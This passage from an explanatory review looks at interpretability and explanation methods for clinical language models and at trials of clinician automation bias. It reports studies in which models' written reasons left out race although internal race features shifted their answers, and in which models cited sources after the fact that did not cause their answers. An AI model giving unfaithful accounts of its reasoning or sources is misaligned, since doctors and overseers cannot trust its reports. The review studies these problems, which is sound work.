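The evidence that the feature affects answers is stronger. The researchers removed the change in Feature 3818 from the activation for the reworded question. This undid an average of 45% of the shift in the model's preference between yes and no, and fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips (15%). The same procedure had almost no effect on 158 cases without a flip. The feature therefore contributes to many flips but rarely explains one completely.

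They then tried setting the feature to zero for every question:

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Every question put into a fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Setting the feature to zero cut flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. It also made the model depend slightly more on the image, so the model did not become more consistent by ignoring the X-ray. Setting an unrelated feature of similar strength to zero left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 15.4%. But using the template to reword each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" achieved two thirds of the reduction with about half the loss in accuracy, and a hospital can do this without access to the model's activations.

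### Do race features reveal bias, and does removing them help?

A doctor might never notice that a patient's race had influenced a model's advice. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for this influence in two Gemma 2 models. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and searched for the internal features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

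The researchers first had to correct many of the feature labels. An existing catalogue described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes that feature responded to heart valve replacements. The feature that best predicted race responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

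Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened this feature while the models read 500 summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race, yet none of their written reasons mentioned race as a factor.

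Strengthening the feature doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of race, because the feature also responds to violence and strengthening it may have suggested violence directly. But a feature that combines race and violence is itself evidence of a harmful association, and the written reasoning showed no sign of it.

Removing the feature reduced bias in a simple task. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black:

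| Condition | Original model | Told to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The benefit of removing race features almost vanished in more realistic tasks, where the models assessed a patient's risk from a record or decided whether to give pain relief. The researchers changed only the stated race and measured how far the models' preference for yes over no shifted. Removing seven race features from the smaller model and nine from the larger one reduced this shift slightly in two of five tests and made no difference in the other three. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced it in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex cases, information about race is spread across features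 that also represent clinical findings, so removing those features could remove the findings too.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, reached a similar conclusion by examining individual neurons, without an autoencoder. They asked three open models to guess a patient's race from sentences in clinical notes that mentioned only the patient's language or country. Meta's Llama 3.1 classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed the signals of neurons associated with the wrong answer. Reversing those linked to explicit racial terms eliminated the original error, and 75% to 100% of the new answers were correct, depending on the model. Reversing those linked to countries and languages had less effect.

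These figures cover only sentences that the models had previously got wrong. Suppressing neurons linked to the word "Asian" should make the models give that answer less often, but it might also cause errors for patients who are Asian. Stronger interventions destabilised the models, and at the highest setting Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave no usable answer in 63% of cases. Hu and colleagues did not test diagnosis or treatment, so their results don't show that editing neurons would make care fairer.

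### Explaining why a search found the wrong document

An assistant that searches the medical literature can fail before it starts writing an answer, by retrieving the wrong passage. Medical search engines often turn each question and passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for passages whose embeddings are similar to the question's. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), who work at the health technology company Doctolib, built a search system whose rankings people can inspect. They passed the embeddings through an autoencoder that keeps at most 64 of 3,072 features active, and ranked passages by the features each passage shared with the question.

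For a question about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A, the system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The acne passage scored higher than the answer passage on the features for laboratory tests, retinoids and monitoring because it used those terms repeatedly. These higher scores outweighed its score of zero for infant health.

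This explanation is more faithful than most, because the system calculates the ranking from the features themselves rather than using them to approximate a separate model. However, the four features shown accounted for just 53% of one passage's score and 35% of the other's, so they leave out much of the calculation. Making the system readable also lowered its performance on most collections. It beat the original embeddings on the collection it was trained for, but did worse on all five others.

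Five medical experts tested the labels of 30 features by reading each label with a passage and judging whether the passage would activate the feature. Their average judgment was right for 27 features. The 30 features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so this result is an upper estimate for the full list. The result also applies only to the search, and an assistant may still ignore or misread a passage it retrieves. Bouchacourt and Brison did not test whether the features could reduce bias.

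### Following the steps from a question to an answer

An autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how they lead to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the steps to an answer in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained 30 million features to replace the model's feed-forward networks. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the next word. They drew the result as an attribution graph, removed the weaker connections and grouped related features by hand.

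In one example, researchers gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In their graph of the model's features, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in Claude itself, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which showed that Claude was using the intermediate step. The graph also contained a shortcut alongside this path, so finding one sensible path doesn't rule out others.

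Lindsey and colleagues applied the same method to a case of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Such a graph is meant to show whether the diagnosis is an intermediate step, like Texas in the first example. If it is, findings in the prompt activate features for pre-eclampsia, which then shape the reply even if Claude never names the disease. Researchers can test this by suppressing those features. If the reply stays the same, the model must be able to produce it another way.

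A graph of the spironolactone advice might contain one path from the potassium result to "stop" and another from the pharmacist's line. That would be close to the explanation an investigator wants, but Lindsey and colleagues describe several limits that would matter here:

- The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.
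- Even in those, the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does.
- The replacement reproduces the model imperfectly. The researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them.
- The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain them.

The last point is a particular problem in medicine because a patient's record may have thousands of words, while the prompt about Dallas has nine, and attention carries information from one part of the record to another. A graph could start from the pharmacist's line without explaining why the model used that line rather than yesterday's blood result.

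Interventions can confirm part of a graph, but some succeed automatically because of how the method works. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

### What keeps these methods from the bedside

An autoencoder can miss concepts that the model represents, so it is risky to conclude anything from a missing feature. O'Neill and colleagues cite work on an earlier Claude model that could name every London borough. An autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. If an explanation of the spironolactone advice lists no feature for pharmacists' suggestions, the autoencoder may have missed that concept.

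The list of features also depends on chance. Two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features if their random starting values differ, according to research that O'Neill and colleagues cite. A hospital and a vendor could therefore get different explanations of the same advice. Sadanandan and Behzadan expect that another autoencoder would still find a feature for phrasing, perhaps under a different number, but they did not train one to check. Interventions only partly solve this problem, because they can show that a feature matters but not that it is the only way to divide up the calculation.

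Many studies use an autoencoder trained on a different version of the model from the one they examine. Ahsan and Wallace applied autoencoders trained on the base Gemma models to instruction-tuned versions, and Sadanandan and Behzadan used one from a general Gemma model to study MedGemma. The interventions worked in both cases, so the versions must share some features. But an autoencoder trained on another version may miss what fine-tuning added. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example in which autoencoders trained on pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while those trained on chat data did. To learn what its own fine-tuning changed, a hospital would need an autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model, or on both versions together.

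Lack of access to a model's weights is a harder limit for most hospitals. Anthropic could trace Claude's computations because it has the weights. The tools it released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) work on popular models with open weights, so a hospital that uses a closed assistant depends on the developer to investigate it. Models used for search are a partial exception. Bouchacourt and Brison's method needs only a model's final embeddings, so they could apply it to a closed Google model that supplies them.

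The Brussels hospital is better placed to read its model's features because it runs an open model on its own server. But it would need an autoencoder for a model with 235 billion parameters. The largest open model whose features Ahsan and Wallace examined has about 20 billion, and they give only a few examples from it.

None of these studies gave clinicians feature-based explanations while they made decisions about patients. The five experts in the search study judged labels, and Wesp and colleagues leave expert evaluation of their image features to future work. A doctor could do little with the fact that Feature 3818 had a strength of 312, but a developer could use it to find out why two wordings of a question get different answers and to check whether the next version of the model still has the fault.

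## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

A doctor on a ward round sees the assistant's advice and perhaps a few sentences of reasoning, not the model's internal features. That reasoning might help the doctor make a good decision even if it doesn't accurately describe how the assistant produced the advice. In controlled trials, explanations sometimes improved clinicians' diagnoses, but convincing explanations also made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Nearly all of the evidence comes from written cases and stored images rather than patient care.

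### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Clinicians show appropriate reliance when they follow correct advice and override wrong advice. They may instead follow wrong advice because of automation bias or reject correct advice because of excessive distrust. A trial that reports only the percentage of correct decisions can't show how often each error occurred.

Suppose an assistant advises two doctors on whether to stop a drug for each of 100 patients, and is right for 80 of them:

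| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Doctor B | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

Suppose an assistant is right for 80 of 100 patients. Doctor A always follows it, while Doctor B catches 16 of its 20 errors but also rejects 16 of its correct recommendations, so each doctor makes 80 right decisions. If a faulty update left the assistant right for only 60 patients and neither doctor changed habits, A would make 60 right decisions and B would still make 80.

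Researchers often measure how frequently people change their first answer to match AI advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". A high switch fraction can be good or bad, depending on whether the advice is correct. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) instead measure how often physicians who are wrong at first adopt the model's correct answer, and how often physicians who are right at first keep their answer when the model is wrong. Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

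### How strong is automation bias?

The bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

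Teaching doctors about AI doesn't seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

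That average includes three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from error-free advice helping the group that received it. The trial can't show whether wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave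 no reasons, so a warning can help without an explanation. But the researchers planted the errors, which other models may catch more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share.

### Heat maps and written explanations

Researchers hoped that explanations would expose bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts an early test, a vignette experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Gaube and colleagues had better results with annotated chest X-rays. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that the annotations significantly helped internal medicine and emergency physicians, while radiologists improved only slightly.

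In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared explanation formats by showing 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with an AI suggestion, such as "pneumonia", and the suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation formats, but participants' reliance on the AI varied by format. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the suggestion was right but its explanation was poor, participants were most accurate with text alone. In both situations, participants given text were more inclined to agree with the AI.

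Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. A highly rated written explanation of a wrong suggestion made participants about 10% more likely to agree with the suggestion than no explanation did. When correct suggestions had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations, text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the suggestion alone.

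Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which format was safest. They ranked text alone highest and heat maps alone lowest. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although Kayser and colleagues had made the two equally accurate.

### A trial in which step-by-step reasoning helped

The most encouraging result for language models comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had one or two CT or MRI images and a description averaging 55 words. The radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

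The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without a language model. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support (95% interval) |
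|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. In one case, a woman had a mass in the socket of her blind right eye and many more in her liver. GPT-4's step-by-step answer correctly identified a melanoma that had spread from the eye, but its list of five diagnoses did not include melanoma.

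Spitzer and colleagues also recorded how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, depending on whether its diagnosis and its explanation were correct:

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
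| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

With the list, radiologists followed a wrong top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages radiologists from considering other diagnoses. That could explain the errors when the list omitted the right answer, but in three of the seven cases with a wrong top diagnosis, the right answer was second on the list.

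### Where did the improvement come from?

Spitzer and colleagues' data give only limited support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They also followed correct advice slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when the explanation was right (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, errors in it should have made them more hesitant.

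Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. That one extra case could account for as much as 5 of the 7.2 points between these groups. After the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct, the group with step-by-step reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. Its advantage over no support shrank to 4.6 points when they adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts.

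In another check, they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On these cases, radiologists scored 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, so step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage. This check is also weak, because the percentages are consistent with only eight cases remaining, and the filter removed the cases in which the format could have mattered most.

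GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the four groups. In such a trial, anything that persuades people to follow the model more often will tend to raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge the advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the same gap in a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. It would be risky for a hospital to make doctors defer more because of these results, since persuasion does the most damage when the model is wrong, and doctors are there partly to catch those cases.

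### Better arguments for wrong diagnoses

A study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 looked at those cases more directly. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a team at Seoul National University Hospital asked 10 readers to diagnose chest images from 100 patients. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* explains that the readers worked first without help and then with one of two models. GPT-5, given radiologists' written descriptions, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right in only 27%, so the researchers could study many cases of wrong advice.

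The researchers scored the quality of each model's written rationale. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones, these odds ratios would lower the first rate to about 16% and raise the second to 53%.

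Two cases show both effects. For a man with diabetes and mucormycosis, a fungal lung infection, the model gave the right diagnosis with an excellent rationale. Three of five readers had been wrong at first, but all five then chose the right answer. For a woman with a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

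The rationale may not be the only cause of that mistake. A wrong diagnosis that closely fits the images is easier to justify and harder to reject, even without a rationale. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign good and bad rationales to the same wrong diagnosis. The cases also came from a teaching collection, so they were probably harder than those clinicians usually see.

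These findings seem to conflict with those of Spitzer and colleagues, who found that radiologists hardly reacted to errors in an explanation. But the two teams may have measured different properties, since a convincing explanation can still contain mistakes. Neither result suggests that readers can reliably use a model's explanation to tell when its conclusion is wrong.

### Do citations make readers more careful?

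A link to a source might encourage more checking than an argument does. Chanda and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answers alongside extracts from guidelines or a textbook. The physicians judged whether each extract supported the model's answer and decided whether to change their own answers.

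Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted the model's correct answers in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answers in 64.6% of the cases where the model was wrong. These averages changed sharply with how the physicians judged the extracts:

| | At least one extract judged supportive | No extract judged supportive |
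|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues warn that such a passage may be more dangerous than no source, because it makes a wrong answer look verified. This warning is relevant to systems like the one in Brussels, which links each answer to documents.

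However, the figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the study did not assign supportive extracts at random. The physicians rated the extracts after seeing the model's answer, so a physician who already found that answer persuasive may have rated the extract as more supportive. No group saw the answer without extracts. The study therefore shows that physicians deferred to the model more often when the extracts seemed to support its answer, but not how much of that deference the citations caused.

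### Expertise helps, but not always enough

Specialist knowledge offers some protection against a persuasive explanation. In the Seoul study, readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. They may also gain less from correct ones, so the people who benefit most from a model's help are often the least able to spot its mistakes. In *The Expertise Paradox*, a study of brain MRI, help from a language model raised the share of cases in which the reader's top three diagnoses included the right one from 43.2% to 62.6% for neurology and neurosurgery residents, but only from 83.1% to 87.5% for neuroradiologists.

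The contrast between clinicians and the public is greater. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes experiments in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. Columbia DBMI puts the number of participants at nearly 800. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation from a language model.

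*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that wrong predictions lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when shown alone and by 21.1% when shown with an explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT IMES) adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The physicians were much harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations clearly helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

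This resistance seems to conflict with the trials in which wrong advice misled trained doctors. The results may differ because some of the explanations in the skin study were deliberately poor. Physicians may be good at dismissing weak arguments but still accept a strong one for a wrong diagnosis, as the readers in Seoul did.

Timing also matters. HospiMedica notes that people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Requiring doctors to record a diagnosis first could protect them from bad advice, but it may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early and had little effect when they came late.

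### What happens in live care?

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks. Its own trial was more realistic because the AI made spoken suggestions during consultations, but these were still simulated.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients, some of whom talked to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. To look for automation bias, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish physicians' notes on these patients from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot. The classifier did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

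This suggests that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but it is weaker evidence about whether they relied on the chatbot appropriately. If the chatbot was usually right, physicians who followed it would write much the same notes as physicians who reached the same conclusions alone. To detect automation bias, researchers would need to know when the chatbot was wrong and how the physicians responded. The trial also tested the chatbot as a whole, so it did not isolate the effect of an explanation.

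### How an unfaithful explanation can still help

Spitzer and colleagues credit step-by-step explanations with helping radiologists evaluate a model's advice. They also acknowledge that a model's explanations can be unfaithful, and that unfaithful ones are of little use for verifying its reasoning. Both can be true because a radiologist can check an explanation against the patient's case without knowing how the model works.

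In the eye melanoma case, GPT-4's explanation cited the mass in the eye socket, the masses in the liver and the years of blindness. A radiologist could check each finding against the description and the scans, then consider whether the findings together suggest melanoma. This would test the diagnosis, but it wouldn't show how GPT-4 reached it.

The check is less reliable when the explanation leaves something out, as when the assistant cites the potassium but not the pharmacist's outdated line. A misleading cue is easier to miss in a hospital record than in a 55-word description, because the record is far longer and a busy doctor will mostly check the facts that the explanation mentions.

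The trials provide little evidence about this risk because Kayser and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues rated whether explanations were medically correct, not whether they were faithful. A direct test would start with cases in which ablation had shown that a misleading line in the record caused the model's wrong advice. Researchers could give every doctor that advice with the same medical argument, but mention the line to only half of them. If the doctors who were told about the line overrode the advice more often, the difference would measure what a faithful explanation adds to a plausible one.

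## What could take the place of an explanation?

Hospitals could perhaps do without an explanation of how a model works, since a doctor can check the model's argument against a patient's record without one. They could ask for sources that a doctor can open, use a model simple enough to need no explanation, or rely on tests of how often the advice is right. Each option suits some tasks, but none shows why a large language model gave a particular patient the advice it did.

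### How an assistant finds its sources

Most assistants that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, as the Brussels hospital's does. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common set-up. For a doctor asking about spironolactone, it would work like this:

1. In advance, the software splits guidelines and other documents into short passages and converts each one into an embedding (a list of numbers).
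2. It converts the doctor's question into an embedding too.
3. It selects the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, numbers them and adds them to the prompt.
4. The model writes its answer and puts a passage number after each claim.

Some systems also check what they retrieve. CORA, the dermatology assistant that Chanda and colleagues tested with physicians, rewrites the query and searches again if it judges the passages insufficient to answer the question. It found sufficient passages within three rounds for only 2,207 of 4,855 exam-style questions. On those questions, retrieval raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 from 76.9% to 85.5%, but that of GPT-5 only from 92.7% to 93.0%. Both gained more on case reports published after their training ended (from 37.5% to 60.2% for Gemma 3 and from 77.1% to 80.5% for GPT-5), presumably because their training data was less likely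 to contain the answers.

The best argument for citations is that a doctor can check a claim without trusting the model that made it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, one doctor gave this as the reason for using Perplexity, an AI search tool that lists its sources. A hospital can also replace an outdated guideline in the collection the model cites without retraining the model. Citations would help considerably in meeting FDA's independent-review criterion if it requires only a sound medical case.

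### Do the sources support the answer?

*When fluency outpaces provenance* sets out three tests that a citation can fail: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A real trial in young adults might support a claim about spironolactone but still be of little use to a doctor treating a 74-year-old with weak kidneys.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates seven models on 800 questions using SourceCheckup, the best-known medical test of whether sources support claims. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

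An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes the method. GPT-4 wrote a question from a medical web page, and the model under test answered it with sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into statements and compared every statement with every source. A statement passed if at least one source supported it. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs.

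Those models are now old, but the problem still appears in newer tests. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Of the overviews on high-risk questions, 17.6% had no citations, compared with 6.4% of those on low-risk questions.

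An assistant could save the doctor some work by quoting the exact words that support each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to do this for 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. They gave every model the same retrieved sections, then checked whether each quotation matched its source and whether it supported the whole claim. These are the results for five of the models, as shares of all their claims:

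| Model | Has a matching quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. A model might claim, for example, that a doctor should stop a drug at a certain potassium level and repeat the test within three days, but quote only the sentence about stopping. The last column shows that the missing support was usually somewhere in the sections the model had read. A developer could therefore fix much of the problem by searching for a better quotation once the answer is written.

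Citing research papers seems to be harder. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers by three open models answering biomedical research questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. People make such mistakes too. *Med-V1* (2026) searched 57,000 pairs of statements and sources in clinical guidelines, and reviewers confirmed 32 cases in which the cited article contradicted the guideline. This is a minimum count of citation errors, because a source can fail to support a statement without contradicting it. Still, *Med-V1* found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced fewer supported claims than human experts.

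It is less clear whether good citations are a sign of a correct answer. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. Chanda and colleagues found a strong relationship for CORA, which was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians judged at least one citation supportive and on 65.8% of the others.

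The type of answer may explain the difference. CORA chose one option per question, so a passage that supported its choice was usually enough to confirm the answer. An overview averages 283 words, and its sources can support most of its statements even when the crucial one is wrong or missing. The physicians' ratings may also partly reflect whether they already agreed with the answer.

### Did the source cause the answer?

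A model can find the right source for a claim it would have made anyway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The model must have retrieved the cited document, and the document must both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that learned the answer in pretraining writes "Berlin", looks for a passage that agrees, and cites it. They call this post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and citation as if the model had relied on the passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of citations as a critical assumption that nobody has verified.

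Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a model's citations by planting words in the wrong passage. They asked a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

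Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Extra training that rewarded correct answers did not lower these rates. Wallat and colleagues had reported rates of up to 57%. According to Khan and Bhuyan, the original test counted only answers that repeated the planted words, and models often repeat them anyway.

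The models were small and the questions were general, so the percentages don't apply to a hospital's assistant. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that keeps citing the passage about Ledger may still have gotten the answer from pretraining.

Some systems attach sources that could not have caused the output. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a conventional classifier predicts whether a patient has diabetes. A separate language model makes its own prediction from the same data and explains it using medical texts. The doctor sees that explanation only when the two predictions agree, which happened 82% of the time. But the classifier never had access to the medical texts, so they can't be the reason for its prediction. Similarly, a quotation that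 software finds after a model has written its answer can't be the reason for that answer.

This may not matter much to the doctor treating the woman with heart failure, because a guideline and her blood result can be good grounds for stopping spironolactone whatever caused the advice. But an investigator couldn't tell from the same citations how the pharmacist's outdated line affected the advice.

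### Rudin's case for transparent models

In the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argued that an explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. If it matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. Otherwise, it is wrong in some cases. An explanation that is right for 90% of patients, for example, misdescribes the model for the other 10%, and users can't tell which patients those are.

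Rudin also disputed the claim that opaque models are more accurate, which is the usual defence of them. When the data consists of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood results, simple models are often about as accurate. One reason is that many models may fit the same data almost equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple.

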